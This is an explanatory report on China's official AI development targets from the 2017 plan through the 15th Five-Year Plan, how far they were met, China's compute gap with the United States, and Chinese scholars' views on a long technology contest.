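# China's official AI goals and Chinese views on the timing of US–China technology competition

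## The 2017 plan and its deadlines for 2020, 2025 and 2030

China's government has set goals with deadlines for artificial intelligence (AI) since 2017. The best known are in the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, or 2017 AI plan, which the State Council, China's cabinet, released on 20 July 2017. It called for China to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, lead in some technologies by 2025, and be a world centre of AI innovation with an AI industry of similar standing by 2030. Later policies, including AI Plus (2025) and the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026–2030), added more targets. The 2017 plan caused alarm in the United States and helped spread the idea there of an AI race between the two countries.

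### What a Chinese plan does

In China, the Communist Party sets the general direction and the government works out the details. The Party's top leaders sit in the Politburo, under Xi Jinping. The State Council heads the executive government, and the ministries beneath it write narrower policies and hand out central funds. *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (Triolo and Goodrich, 2018) describes how these bodies began carrying out the 2017 AI plan. The Ministry of Science and Technology, a small ministry that controls most central research money, led an implementation office with 15 other agencies. The National Development and Reform Commission, the main planning agency, could give quick grants to AI firms. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (the industry ministry from here on) handled industrial policy.

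A plan of this kind signals priorities and leaves the budget to others. In its covering notice to *A New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017), the State Council told every province, ministry and institution under its direct control to "carefully implement" the text. It wanted a funding system "guided by the financial administration and dominated by the market", according to the *Full Translation* (2017) by DigiChina, a project now at Stanford University that translates Chinese technology policy. The OECD's *National New Generation AI Plan*, an entry in a database of national policies, lists the plan's yearly spending as "Don't know".

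The recipients of the notice then wrote their own plans. Shanghai had one by November 2017, and a technology zone in Wuhan set up a fund of 200 million yuan a year. The industry ministry issued a three-year action plan in December. The Ministry of Education issued its *AI Innovation Action Plan for Institutions of Higher Education* (2018) in April, and Jiangsu province followed in May. The *Work Plan Unveiling the Key Tasks for Innovation* (2018), a government document translated by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), lists 16 fields, from vehicles to AI chips, with goals for 2020 and forms for firms that want state support.

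It is unclear how much the plan shaped events. *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017) gives its English translators' readings of it. Rogier Creemers, a scholar of Chinese law and technology at Leiden, thought the plan was no moonshot because it had too many aims, little detail on how to reach them, and some passages meant only to placate rival departments. But he also warned against dismissing it, because officials spend real political capital on such a text. Paul Triolo and Graham Webster thought the plan reflected a science ministry's effort to stay relevant as it lost influence. Private companies held the data and the best-paid engineers, and had started work on AI well before the State Council did. Triolo and Goodrich concluded that the government was "riding a wave". If they were right, China's meeting a target is weak evidence that the plan worked.

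### Where it came from

Four influences come up in accounts of the plan's origins, and the evidence for them is uneven.

The firmest earlier programme is the *“Internet+” Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan* of May 2016, available from CSET, which the State Council cited as groundwork. Its goals for 2018 included a market "at the 100-billion level" in yuan, several world-leading companies, and technology at parity with the rest of the world. The 2017 AI plan set much the same parity goal for 2020 instead.

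There is strong circumstantial evidence that the Chinese Academy of Engineering's work on "AI 2.0" influenced the 2017 plan. Elsa Kania, one of the plan's translators, used that label for its research agenda, which covers big data intelligence, cross-media intelligence (systems that combine text, images and sound), swarm intelligence, human–machine hybrids and autonomous systems. In November 2017, the science ministry set up an expert committee to advise on the plan. Its head, Pan Yunhe, was a member of the Academy, and most of the other members were also academicians.

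The evidence is weaker for the influence of AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. *Artificial intelligence industry in China*, a Wikipedia article, lists the match as one of several competing explanations for China's turn to AI. The White House published two reports on AI policy in October 2016, and nine months later the State Council wrote that the major developed countries were bringing out AI strategies and trying "to seize the initiative". But the plan's account of the strategic situation mentions neither the reports nor the match. Both probably helped the plan's sponsors make their case, though the text doesn't show how much.

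### The diagnosis and the three steps

The State Council called AI "a new focus of international competition" and wanted China to build a "first-mover advantage". It said China was second in the world in AI papers and patents, led in speech and visual recognition, and had a great deal of data and a large market. But it listed more weaknesses than strengths, including far too few top researchers and a lack of "major original results" in areas such as basic theory, core algorithms, key equipment and high-end chips.

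The State Council had domestic aims as well as competitive ones. It wanted AI to revive slowing growth, help care for an ageing population, and give the authorities early warning of threats to "social stability". Creemers thought foreign readers overlooked these aims.

| Deadline | Quality goal | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Technology and applications in step with advanced world levels; industry in the international first tier | over 150 billion yuan | over 1 trillion yuan |
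| 2025 | Major breakthroughs in basic theories; some technologies and applications world-leading; AI the main force in industrial upgrading | over 400 billion yuan | over 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | Theories, technologies and applications at world-leading levels; China a world centre of AI innovation | over 1 trillion yuan | over 10 trillion yuan |

The core industry consists of businesses that make AI, and the related industries are those that AI drives. At the July 2017 exchange rate, a trillion yuan was about $148 billion.

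Growing from 150 billion to 400 billion yuan in five years requires growth of about 22% a year, and reaching a trillion in the next five requires about 20%. Those rates are fast for an industry but not extreme for a young technology. The targets for related industries require faster growth at first, about 38% a year between 2020 and 2025, and then about 15% a year.

### "The primary centre" or "a major centre"

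The plan's most quoted goal is for China to become 世界主要人工智能创新中心 by 2030. DigiChina translates the phrase as "the world's primary AI innovation center", and Kania also used "premier". But Chinese has no articles, and 主要 (zhuyao) can mean either "main" or "major". It can describe the single main reason for something or a country's many major cities.

China's own English-language outlets used the weaker sense of the phrase. The State Council's *China issues guideline on artificial intelligence development* (2017), a summary published on the day of release, uses "a global innovation center in this field". Zhang (2017), in *China issues guideline for developing artificial intelligence*, wrote "an innovation center" for the state newspaper China Daily. In 2021 Xinhua, the state news agency, described the goal as becoming one of the world's major hubs. Foreign sources often stated a stronger goal.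 Global Trade Alert's *State Council released plan to nurture artificial intelligence (AI) industry* (2017) gives the aim as becoming the "unquestioned world leader", and CSET's *China's Advanced AI Research* gives it as becoming "the world's leading AI power by 2030".

On DigiChina's reading, China set itself a date for overtaking the United States, because there can be only one primary centre. If the goal was instead to become a major centre, China could meet it without displacing anyone, and may well have done so already. The Chinese grammar allows both readings. The official English supports the weaker one, but a government writing for foreigners has reasons to sound modest, and in the same 2030 step the State Council also wanted China "occupying the commanding heights of AI technology". The safest reading is that China aimed for the top rank by 2030 but did not commit itself to being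 there alone.

### How the 2020 step turned out

The industry ministry's action plan (DigiChina's *Translation*, 2018) set numerical targets for individual products by 2020, which are easier to check than the 2017 plan's general descriptions. Chinese speech recognition was to be 96% accurate on average across different settings, and 92% at a distance of five metres. Face recognition in complex, moving scenes was to detect more than 97% of faces and identify more than 90% correctly. Translation between Chinese and English was to be more than 85% accurate. Chips for training neural networks were to reach 128 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision.

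By the companies' account, speech recognition met its target early. China Electronics News' *2020年全国工业和信息化工作会议 特刊* (2019), a special issue for an industry-ministry conference, reported recognition rates above 97% for the main platforms, including Baidu and iFlytek, in December 2019. It gave no test conditions, and recognition rates depend heavily on noise and distance.

Tsinghua University's *Report on Artificial Intelligence Development 2011-2020* placed China's research output just behind America's in more than ten subfields, including machine learning and chip technology, and ahead in multimedia and the internet of things. China still had to catch up in robotics, knowledge engineering and the theory of computation, among others. "In step with advanced levels" fairly describes China's record in applications and research volume, but is less accurate for its theoretical work.

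It is hard to tell whether China met its 2020 target of 150 billion yuan for the core AI industry, because estimates of the industry's size differ widely. In September 2020, Wang Zhijun, a vice-minister of industry, put the core industry at only 51 billion yuan at the end of 2019, according to Xinhua's *Scale of China's core AI industry hit 51b yuan in 2019* (2020). It would have had to nearly triple in a year to reach the target. Four months later, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the same ministry, put the AI industry at 303.1 billion yuan for 2020, up 15.1% from 2019. That implies about 263 billion yuan for 2019, five times Wang's figure.

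According to Global Times' *Nation’s AI revenues reaching $71.8 billion last year* (2023), the ministry later reported growth of 700% between 2019 and 2022, equivalent to doubling every year. If the growth was even, the ministry's figure for 2020 would be about 100 billion yuan, a third below the target, while CAICT's was twice the target. Xinhua's *Output of China's AI industry to reach 160b yuan by 2020* (2018) gives an earlier estimate of more than 70 billion yuan for 2017. Compared with the ministry's series, that would mean the industry shrank by a quarter between 2017 and 2019, during a boom, so the estimates clearly measure different things.

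### 2025, and a 2030 figure already behind

Official totals were later far ahead of the plan. In June 2022 the industry minister, Xiao Yaqing, said the core AI industry was worth more than 400 billion yuan, according to Global Times' *Value of China's core AI industry surpasses 400 bln yuan* (2022), which met the 2025 target about three years early. In March 2026 a later minister, Li Lecheng, put the industry's 2025 total at more than 1.2 trillion yuan, according to Xinhua's *China's core AI industry scale tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025* (2026). By the government's own count, China had passed the 2030 target five years early. As late as 2023, a state research institute had forecast only 600 billion yuan for 2026.

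Part of that surge is surely real. Chatbots and other generative AI became a mass business after 2022, and no sensible change of definition could conjure up the whole increase. But the yardstick has not held still, and the newer figures fit together little better than the old ones:

- CAICT's *人工智能产业发展研究报告（2025年）* (2026), a yearly report on the industry, has more than 900 billion yuan for 2024. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Developed into “Top AI City”* (2025) gives the capital nearly 350 billion that year and calls this half the national total, which would make the total about 700 billion.
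- Shanghai estimated its own AI industry at more than 550 billion yuan in 2025, in the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai AI sector generates an estimate of over $78 billion in 2025* (2026). That is nearly half of Li's figure for the whole country, from a city that may well count more broadly than the ministry does.
- CAICT later put growth in 2025 at 40%. Starting from more than 900 billion, that gives at least 1.26 trillion, so either "more than 1.2 trillion" was an understatement or CAICT had revised 2024 downwards.

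China Daily's *AI industry surpasses 1.2t yuan in '25* (2026) gives CAICT's breakdown of the 2025 total: 55% applications, 38% foundations such as computing infrastructure, and 7% models and frameworks. The makers of AI models and the software for building them thus account for roughly 84 billion yuan. Judging by CAICT's growth rates for each part, about half of the 2025 increase came from the foundations. A boom in building data centres can therefore raise the total quickly, regardless of the quality of the models. Nine years after the State Council set the targets, CAICT has led the drafting of two standards on what counts as the AI sector and as an AI company, which should make later figures easier to compare. The ministers' headline announcements in 2022 and 2026 left out the related industries, so there is no official figure to compare with the 5 trillion yuan goal for those industries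 in 2025.

China has a good case that it met the 2025 quality goal of bringing "some technologies and applications" to a world-leading level. Li reported that China ranked first in the world in downloads of open-source AI models, which anyone may use and adapt. CAICT said that GRPO, a training algorithm from the Chinese company DeepSeek, was the most widely used for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) in large models. Calling AI the "main driving force" of industrial upgrading, another 2025 goal, looks premature. By Li's count, slightly more than 30% of manufacturers with yearly revenue of at least 20 million yuan had adopted AI by the end of 2025, and adoption can mean very limited use.

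The goal of "major breakthroughs in basic theories" is the hardest to judge because the State Council attached no test to it. GRPO is influential, but whether a better training method counts as basic theory or good engineering is subjective. CAICT's report credits DeepSeek with showing that Chinese developers can lead with limited resources, but it also observes that Chinese models with a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) brought no leap like that of OpenAI's o1.

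When officials wrote tests for theoretical work, the tests were narrow. *科技创新2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2020年度第一批项目申报指南建议*, a draft call for research proposals under the plan, would require one team to build a brain-inspired network of at least a million artificial neurons that can learn and remember. A team could do this without changing how anyone understands intelligence. The State Council had also promised yearly assessments and a mid-term evaluation, but the OECD's entry on the plan, last updated in April 2023, has "No" under "Evaluated".

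China's lag is clearer in chips. *2025年人工智能产业及赋能新型工业化创新任务揭榜挂帅申报指南*, a list of research tasks for which companies could compete, sets a 2027 goal of a training chip with at least 90% of the computing performance of advanced foreign ones, which implies that Chinese chips were still behind. In December 2026, Wei Wei, head of the industry ministry's science and technology department, repeated the 1.2 trillion yuan figure in Xinhua's *China's core AI industry tops 1.2 trillion yuan* (2026). Wei said the ministry would still push for breakthroughs in areas including high-end chips and underlying algorithms. The State Council had listed both as weaknesses in 2017.

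## Xi Jinping on self-reliance and the newer targets for 2027, 2030 and 2035

Xi Jinping discussed the weaknesses listed in the 2017 plan at two Politburo study sessions on AI, in October 2018 and April 2025. At a study session, an expert lectures the Party's top leaders on one subject, Xi gives a speech, and state media publish a summary. Leaders also use these sessions to signal their wishes to lower officials. Between the two sessions, the United States began restricting China's access to advanced chips. This gave far more urgency to self-reliance (自立自强), the policy of making key technologies without depending on foreign suppliers.

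### The 2018 study session

Gao Wen, a Peking University professor who advised on carrying out the 2017 plan, gave the lecture on 31 October 2018. In the summary translated by DigiChina, Xi called AI a "strategic handhold" for gaining "the initiative in global science and technology competition". He compared AI to a lead goose because progress in it would pull other fields along. He wanted China to be in the front ranks of AI theory. He also told officials to pay attention to "the structure of our shortcomings" and keep core technologies "firmly grasped in our own hands".

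The summary does not mention chips. Xi spent much of the speech on uses for AI, including industrial upgrading, health care, education, elderly care and public security. To address the risks, he wanted more research on law and ethics, and he wanted AI to be "secure, reliable, and controllable".

### From aim to necessity

In May 2019, the United States put Huawei, which makes phones, telecoms equipment and chips, on the Entity List, meaning that suppliers needed a licence to sell it American technology. Huawei lost much of its access to that technology. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源昇腾平台生产级推理代码DeepInfer 已承接V4.1 Flash流量* (2026), an article from the Chinese news site Phoenix, describes this as the moment when many Chinese technology companies first saw concretely that a chip or an operating system could suddenly become an impassable barrier. In October 2021, Xi called for national independence in digital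 technologies in another Politburo speech, which DigiChina translated as *Xi Jinping's Speech to the Politburo Study Session on the Digital Economy* (2022). Self-reliance was therefore well established before the broader American controls.

Those controls began in October 2022. They limited sales of advanced chips, and the machines that make them, to all of China, so every Chinese AI developer now faced a version of Huawei's problem. The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, judged in 2025 that the early effect had been modest, because Chinese companies had stockpiled chips and the American chip designer Nvidia had designed new ones that complied with the rules. In late 2022, however, the controls seemed to pose a major and perhaps existential risk to Chinese AI. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and its abilities made clear that Chinese developers had fallen behind.

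The controls thus changed Chinese policy more by threatening future supply than by cutting current supply. Companies could still buy some foreign chips, but they could no longer count on buying the next generation. They had been able to put off self-reliance while better foreign products were on sale, but now they needed it to keep up.

### The 2025 study session

By the second session, on 25 April 2025, DeepSeek had released a model that put China close to the frontier. Xi was more specific this time about what China lacked. According to Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), he wanted the country to concentrate on "high-end microchips and foundational software" and build an AI system of hardware and software under its own control. The state broadcaster's version, translated by the newsletter Sinocism, also includes an admission that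 "shortcomings remain" in basic theory and key core technologies. In Sinocism's view, the speech was bad news for Nvidia's business in China and good news for Huawei's.

As with the 2017 plan, how ambitious Xi sounds depends partly on the translation. In CSET's version, he explains how to "win superiority" in AI, while Sinocism's version uses "gain the advantage". The Chinese word, 优势, commonly means an advantage, which a country can have without being ahead overall.

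Specialists disagreed about how much was new. In DigiChina's *Forum* on the session, Paul Triolo called the chip passage "a direct response" to what Chinese leaders probably saw as an existential threat from falling behind and from American policy. Helen Toner of CSET was struck by how closely the summary matched earlier Party messages. The summary mentioned neither large language models nor artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually meaning AI that matches people at most mental work. The lecturer, Zheng Nanning, specialized in computer vision and pattern recognition rather than the areas then booming. Both readings fit the texts. Xi had wanted China to control core technologies since at least 2018, but the explicit instruction on chips and basic software was new.

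Applications were still central. Xi wanted businesses to lead an innovation system that included universities, research institutes and users, and he wanted AI to speed up science as well as industry. Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, concluded that China saw its competition with the United States as one it could win through adoption, not as a race to AGI. The summary supports the claim about adoption better than the claim about AGI, because the absence of AGI from a short public text is weak evidence that China is indifferent to it.

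Xi's language on risk was stronger than in 2018. He spoke of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and wanted systems to monitor the technology, give early warning and respond to emergencies. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, noted that Chinese leaders had not called AI's risks "unprecedented" before, but that Xi named no specific risk. They doubted that the speech would do much to speed up safety rules. Xi ended by calling AI a potential "international public good" and promising help for poorer countries, a subject absent from the 2018 summary.

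Xi did not want every part of China to pursue AI in the same way. At a two-day meeting on cities in July 2025, which the state-run Xinhua covered in *Xi addresses Central Urban Work Conference, listing priorities for urban development* (2025), he complained that officials' new projects were always "the same few things: artificial intelligence, computing power, new-energy vehicles". Bloomberg Law's *Xi Questions Local Officials on EV, AI Plans in Rare Rebuke* (2025) quotes him, from the front page of the People's Daily, asking whether every province should be developing these industries. He was objecting to duplication at a time of falling prices and trade tension, not to AI itself.

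### AI Plus and the 90% target

Six weeks later, the State Council set new targets for the use of AI. Its policy, AI Plus, covers six fields: science and technology, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance and global cooperation. The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the “Artificial Intelligence+” Initiative* (2025) gives these deadlines:

| Deadline | Adoption of new-generation smart terminals and agents | Other goals |
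|---|---|---|
| 2027 | over 70% | Broad and deep integration of AI with the six fields; rapid growth in the core industries of the "intelligent economy" |
| 2030 | over 90% | The intelligent economy a major source of China's growth |
| 2035 | no figure | China fully in a new stage of "intelligent economy and smart society" |

The State Council's 90% target for 2030 is for the adoption of smart terminals and agents. Smart terminals include AI-equipped phones and computers, connected cars, robots, smart-home devices and wearables, while agents are programs that carry out tasks with some independence. The State Council set no target for the share of output, companies or jobs that would involve AI, but press accounts often describe the figure as a plan to put AI in 90% of the economy. *China Wants to Integrate AI Into 90 Percent of Its Economy*, a Carnegie commentary by Singer (2025), uses this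 description in its title.

It also did not explain, alongside the targets, what the percentages measure. They could refer to people, households, businesses or devices in use, and how hard the targets are to meet depends greatly on which. People replace their phones every few years, so if an AI-equipped phone counts, China could reach a high figure largely through ordinary upgrades. Getting 90% of businesses to use agents for serious work would be much harder.

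Scott Singer, a Carnegie fellow, expected AI Plus to fall short for lack of money. Venture funding for Chinese AI start-ups had fallen by nearly half in a year, and the $4.7 billion raised in the second quarter of 2025 was the lowest quarterly figure in a decade. The property market had slumped, youth unemployment was above 17%, and indebted local governments could only partly replace private investors. AI also costs more to introduce than earlier technologies. A hospital, for example, may need months or years to fit a model to its medical procedures, existing systems and legal duties.

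The best precedent on the other side is Internet Plus, a similar policy of the mid-2010s that Singer himself describes. The central government signalled what it wanted, and local governments and private investors paid for many competing projects. Plenty failed, but internet services spread through the economy. China's share of the world's equity funding for AI start-ups also rose from 11% in 2016 to 48% in 2017. Singer answers that mobile payments and food delivery already worked when companies began to expand them, whereas AI needs continuing research to work reliably in each new setting.

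Singer's point about funding is now somewhat weaker. In March 2026, Triolo reported in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) on the new Five-Year Plan that some large Chinese banks aimed to increase loans to innovative companies by about 30%. AI chip designers and model developers, including Moore Threads and Zhipu, had also raised money on the Shanghai and Hong Kong stock markets. Singer's point about the cost of integration holds up better, but it mainly casts doubt on the goal of "broad and deep integration". China could reach 90% adoption of smart terminals and agents even if many hospitals and factories still made little use of AI.

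### The 15th Five-Year Plan

In March 2026, China's government made AI Plus part of its national plan for 2026 to 2030. Martin Chorzempa, an economist at the Peterson Institute in Washington, counted 52 mentions of AI in the plan, compared with six in the 2021 plan. Triolo thought AI had gone from one priority among many to "the organizing logic" of a wider industrial transformation. He pointed out that officials wrote the 2021 plan before the main export controls and before generative AI took off. AI therefore received much more attention in the new plan, but the count alone isn't enough to tell how much of the increase was due to American pressure and how much to ChatGPT.

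China's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)* uses its strongest language for the technologies that AI depends on. In translation, it promises "unconventional measures" to achieve "decisive breakthroughs" in integrated circuits, machine tools, high-end instruments, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing. A separate passage lists AI, quantum technology and biotechnology as frontiers where China should advance. For chips, the government wants better manufacturing of both older and more advanced designs, along with domestic equipment, materials, processors and high-density memory. But none of the plan's 20 headline indicators specifically measures progress in chips or AI. The closest is a rise in the core digital industries' share of GDP, from 10.5% in 2024 to 12.5% in 2030.

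The government also wants to get more out of the chips China already has. It plans a national computing network, with a platform to monitor capacity and direct work to data centres that aren't fully used. Kendra Schaefer, a partner at the consultancy Trivium China, saw this as a response to the export controls. She cited CAICT figures that put China's cloud utilisation rate at about 28%, compared with roughly 60% in the United States. Local governments had built data centres to meet official targets, often without enough demand or electricity, and state bodies had kept their own small facilities. Xi had complained about the rush to build a few months earlier.

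A network of pooled data centres can send thousands of separate requests to idle machines in different cities. It is a poor substitute for one big site when training a large model, which usually requires many chips with very fast connections between them. The government promised feasibility studies for "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters, a more tentative commitment than its plans for the network.

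State purchasing is meant to give Chinese suppliers a market. The government would encourage public bodies to buy computing as a service, support the leasing of computing power, and buy more products that Chinese companies developed themselves. Charles Sun of the Yale School of Management described how these policies work together. The finance ministry had proposed a 20% price advantage for domestic products in public tenders, and subsidies had reportedly cut electricity costs by up to half for some data centres with Chinese AI chips. Zhipu had adapted its models to chips from Huawei and Cambricon, another Chinese designer, before the government finished the plan, because public-sector customers had come to expect it. Sun worried mainly that the state might be steering companies towards technology that would turn out to be unsound.

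The plan's target is for spending on research and development to grow by more than 7% a year after inflation, though some accounts misreport it as 7% of GDP. China's research spending was 2.8% of GDP in 2025. If it grew by 7% a year while the economy grew by 4.5% to 5%, it would reach about 3.1% of GDP in 2030. The target is less demanding than it may sound, since research spending grew by 9.1% in 2025 and the government classes the target as "anticipatory", not binding.

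### The gap in computing power

Schaefer thought that making advanced chips had become an engineering problem, and that the state could do little more to speed it up. Estimates from late 2026 show how large the problem still is. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. They counted and measured the cooling units in satellite images, then used these to estimate how much power the buildings could use and how many Huawei chips the site probably held.

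Cottier and Bye's best estimate for Horinger was about 113,000 chips, with as much computing power as 81,000 of Nvidia's H100, a common yardstick for AI chips. That is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The estimate is rough, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, or about 3% to 12% of Colossus 2. They found only two other sites in China likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Epoch AI's data page *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will reach the equivalent of 141,000 H100s by early 2028.

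Comparing single sites can mislead because a country could spread its chips across many smaller ones, but the gap in chip production is larger still. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimated that Huawei would produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia, and thought it unlikely to catch up by 2030. One bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips quickly. In a longer report, Epoch AI forecast that Nvidia's lead in the supply of this memory would shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028 as Chinese production grew, but that its lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory would grow from nearly threefold to ninefold. On this forecast, making more memory in China would ease the shortage, but Huawei's chips would still fall further behind in performance.

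Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, is more optimistic. In an interview reported in *Huawei’s Ren Zhengfei on Trump* (Stan, 2026), he predicted that China would still overtake the United States in chips, and he thanked President Trump.

For now, Chinese companies also rely on computing power abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian report based on the South China Morning Post, puts China's remote use of foreign capacity at the equivalent of a million H100s in 2026, about 12 times the Horinger estimate, and gives a forecast of 2.8 million by the end of 2027. In November 2026, a few weeks after that report, the US Commerce Department announced new controls on remote access to American technology. Dent (2026), in *The Gulf Is America's Next AI Security Test*, called them the most serious attempt yet to close loopholes in the controls, but argued that significant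 ones remained. If the new rules work, Chinese developers will need domestic chips sooner than they had planned.

There is good evidence that those chips can now do important commercial work. On 1 December 2026, DeepSeek released the software it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei's Ascend 950 chips. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026), the system was already handling substantial customer traffic. Over two hours, the median wait for the start of an answer was 277 milliseconds, even though requests averaged about 98,000 tokens (words or parts of words). DeepSeek supplied these figures itself, and the system did not have to process most of the input afresh because it reused stored results from earlier requests.

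Phoenix's article presents the release as a sign that China's model developers are helping to build the domestic chip industry as well as buying from it. Their help matters because Huawei needs good software as well as good hardware to win customers from Nvidia. But the release is for running a finished model, which is generally easier to move to new chips than training one. DeepSeek also hasn't committed itself to Huawei alone, since the same software supports Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

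## How long Chinese scholars, engineers and officials expect the contest to last

Many Americans in AI companies and government expect their contest with China to be short. They think AGI is a few years away, so they expect the lead to be decided by about 2030. In *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, Qian (2026) traces much of this view to a belief in recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI. Each advance would then speed up the next, and whoever started first would pull further ahead. In January 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted that something equivalent to AGI could arrive in 12 to 24 months. Sam Altman of OpenAI is aiming for AI that builds its own successor in 2028.

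The American claim is that AGI will come soon and that the country that builds it first will keep its lead. Chinese writers who expect a long contest often reject the idea that AGI will come soon. But they could accept it and still expect a long contest if a country that built AGI a year later could catch up.

### The official view of the years to 2030

In July 2018, Xi Jinping told a business forum of the BRICS countries (Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa) that the next ten years would be crucial for the world economy's shift to new sources of growth, including AI. He also expected the balance of power between countries to change faster. That decade ends in 2028, close to the American dates, but Xi was describing a period of change and did not say that a country would win or lose anything at the end of it.

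China's government takes a similar view in the opening chapter of the 15th Five-Year Plan. It describes a world changing faster than at any time in a century, in which "strategic opportunities exist alongside risks and challenges". It expects rivalry between major countries to intensify. In response, it wants China to concentrate on its own affairs and "secure strategic initiative in fierce international competition".

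In DigiChina's forum on the plan, Martin Chorzempa compared this goal with the American government's aim of "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The Chinese goal is looser. The original phrase, printed in Sinocism's *China’s 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, is 赢得战略主动. The last two characters, 主动 (zhudong), mean the initiative, as in chess or war, where one side is free to act and the other has to react. A country can hold the initiative without being ahead overall, and can later lose it. Xi used nearly the same word about AI at the 2018 study session, so China's leaders have had this aim for at least eight years.

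The government also treats 2030 as a stage on the way to 2035, when it wants to have largely modernised the country. But it is in a hurry, and Chorzempa noticed how often the plan's drafters want AI work to "accelerate". Meicen Sun, an information scientist quoted in MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026), thinks Chinese policymakers were worried five years earlier about falling too far behind the United States and now see a real chance to lead.

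### Strategic stalemate

Some Chinese analysts think the two countries are in a "strategic stalemate" (战略相持), a term from Mao Zedong's *On Protracted War*. Mao gave these lectures in 1938, after Japan had taken Shanghai and Nanjing. He rejected both the view that China was bound to lose and the view that it could win quickly. He expected China first to defend itself against a stronger enemy. In the stalemate that followed, Japan would be too stretched to advance, and China would wear it down while building up its own strength. China would counterattack and win only after this phase. Mao thought the stalemate would be the hardest phase, because people would be tempted to give up.

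Huang Renwei, an international relations scholar, estimated in 2022 that the stalemate with the United States would last about 30 years, from 2021 to 2050. According to Benjamin Nuland, a history student at Yale who surveyed this literature, Huang expects bouts of confrontation lasting three to five years, separated by shorter calm periods that would let China absorb the damage and prepare for the next round. Huang wants the United States to accept China as an equal and, unlike Mao, does not expect the other side's defeat.

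The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank under the Ministry of State Security, published a report on 13 May 2026, the day President Trump arrived in Beijing for a summit. CICIR's analysts argued that an initial stalemate, dating from the trade dispute of the late 2010s, had become a "comprehensive" one. They attributed this to China's growing strength, its ability to withstand American economic pressure, and its resistance to containment, the Chinese description of American efforts to hold the country back. *Lost in Translation* (Garcia, 2026) compares the report's Chinese and English versions.

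Zenel Garcia, who teaches at the US Army War College, thinks the report implies a later phase in which China goes on the offensive, although CICIR's analysts did not name one. His best evidence is that the Chinese text uses Maoist formulas, such as seeking cooperation through struggle, which the English version makes less clear. He also notes that Xi and the foreign ministry did not use "strategic stalemate" in public in the weeks after the summit. He takes this as a sign that the idea is part of the security services' internal thinking, but it could equally mean that China's leaders don't accept it.

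During the Biden administration, Chen Wenxin, CICIR's director of American studies, used the term to argue that a stalemate could lead to peaceful coexistence, according to Chatham House's *The struggle for the global order*. The term therefore doesn't have to imply a coming offensive.

The analogy with Mao's war works only if time favours the weaker side. Yan Xuetong, a prominent foreign policy scholar at Tsinghua University, has warned that American decline is only relative and may not go as China expects. Nuland points out that a breakthrough in AGI could upset any steady shift in power. Analysts who forecast decades of stalemate therefore assume that no single technology will settle the contest, whereas the American claim is that one will.

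### Strategies for a long contest

In September 2025, two Chinese scholars applied the idea of stalemate to AI and chips. Huang Ping, who studies innovation at the Chinese University of Hong Kong's Shenzhen campus, thinks the United States was once a generation ahead in AI but now has only certain advantages within the same generation. In an essay translated in Sinification's *China's AI Path and the Needham Question*, he expects a long tug-of-war over performance, cost and applications. He considers China weak at inventing new things ("from 0 to 1") and strong at improving inventions and selling them at scale ("from 1 to 10").

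Huang would therefore put less money into basic research. He would have hospitals, schools, transport systems and state companies buy more AI, to give developers customers and feedback. He thinks China doesn't need to beat the United States, and that "not losing" would be a win.

This strategy requires American discoveries to keep reaching China. Huang argues that governments can block particular technologies but cannot stop basic knowledge from spreading. His argument is reasonable for published research, but weaker for the methods behind the best American models, which are mostly closed. If each generation of AI also helped to build the next, arriving late would hurt China more each time. Huang still thinks China must move quickly. He describes the race as "counted in days" and believes its outcome could reshape the world's economy, politics and values.

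Di Dongsheng, a professor at Renmin University in Beijing who often meets government officials, doubts the American forecast. In *China's AI Strategy*, he suggests that AI may keep getting closer to the "singularity", the point at which machines surpass people, without ever reaching it. He expects a bubble in AI investment to peak between 2026 and 2030 and then burst.

Di wants China to get its AI into as many countries as possible in the meantime, through subsidies and diplomatic pressure, even at a loss if necessary. More than six billion people live outside China and the United States, and he thinks their data and money will determine whose AI improves faster. He likens China's free, open models to Mao's civil war strategy of "encircling the cities from the countryside".

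Di sees a stalemate in chips and expects China to go on the offensive there within five years. For AI as a whole, he wants China to spend thirty years driving down prices, as it did with manufactured goods. One of his reasons for doubting the American boom, that some firms had found AI less efficient than programmers at writing code, now looks outdated. Qian reports that the Chinese developer MiniMax said in February 2026 that AI was generating 80% of its new code.

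Other scholars worry that China could slow itself down by relying too much on its own resources. Li Wei, also at Renmin University, compares the contest to the arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union. According to Chatham House, he warns that innovation can't come only from the state or from an economically isolated country, and that it also needs private investment and an international flow of talent. Huang Ping also opposes pursuing complete autonomy in AI, and would open China's AI industry to foreign partners even if other countries did not reciprocate.

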